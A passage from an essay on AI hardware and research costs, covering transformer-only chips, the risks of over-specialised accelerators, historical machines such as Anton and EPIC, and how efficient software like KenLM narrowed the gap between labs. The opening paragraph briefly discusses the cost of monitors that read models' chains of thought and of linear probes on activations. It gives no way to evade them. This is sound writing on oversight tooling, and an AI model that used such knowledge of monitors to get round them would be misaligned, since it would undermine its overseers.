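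Etched has taken the opposite approach with a chip built only for transformers, which it claims runs them far faster than a GPU. If that is true, a developer could check more chains of thought for the same money, because the monitor that reads them is usually a transformer too. A linear probe would benefit only if the chip let software read the activations inside the model. The chip would be no use for an architecture that isn't a transformer, and it would make the transformers competing with that architecture even cheaper to run.

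Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg propose on Computer Architecture Today that hardware is already too specialised if it cannot run new approaches as they emerge. A chip designed to run only transformers fails this test. It is also risky for its maker, because a new form of attention could make it obsolete within a few years.

They would rather make the dominant accelerators more general, as NVIDIA did when it made graphics chips programmable. They see a circular obstacle, in which nobody uses unusual hardware because software doesn't support it, and nobody writes that software because the hardware has no users. They suggest using AI to search for chips and algorithms that work well together, which might break this cycle.

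Yazdanbakhsh describes Anton, a 2008 machine built to simulate molecules, which was 500 times as fast as the ordinary hardware of its day. Its builders already knew that faster simulations would be valuable, whereas nobody yet knows how much researchers would learn from a large weight-sparse network. EPIC, a processor design from the 1990s, relied on compilers to find work that the chip could do in parallel. The compilers weren't ready, existing software didn't suit the design, and it failed commercially. A sparse chip without good software could also fail commercially.

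Yazdanbakhsh also recommends that academics publish their negative results, which requires no new chips. This would help most if they recorded how much of the chip's speed each failed idea reached, so that others could tell whether the idea was bad or the hardware suited it poorly.

### What cheaper tools don't supply

Software has helped close the gap between rich and poor laboratories before. In 2005 Google presented a translation system trained on over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores, and academic researchers feared that their work had become pointless. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recount how the gap closed in 2013, when an academic group with modest hardware clearly won a competition for translation into English. They give much of the credit to KenLM, an efficient library for building language models.

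But this took eight years, during which computers kept getting cheaper, and the well-funded groups had begun to look for quicker gains elsewhere. Saphra and colleagues note that the computation used for leading models has been growing much faster than chips improve. A small group with better software can match older models, which is enough for many interpretability experiments, but it is unlikely to catch up with the newest ones.

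Researchers also need a trained model to start from, even if they have a fast kernel. For weight-sparse networks, a funder might therefore do more good by paying for one large training run and releasing the result, as Google did with its sparse autoencoders, than by paying for better kernels.

Private training has already had most of the help that software can give, and a better kernel wouldn't let it use smaller batches.

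Coding agents like the one used to write Vibecheck may soon make it easy to build a verifier for any network small enough to verify. The researcher would still have to write a formula for what the network must never do.
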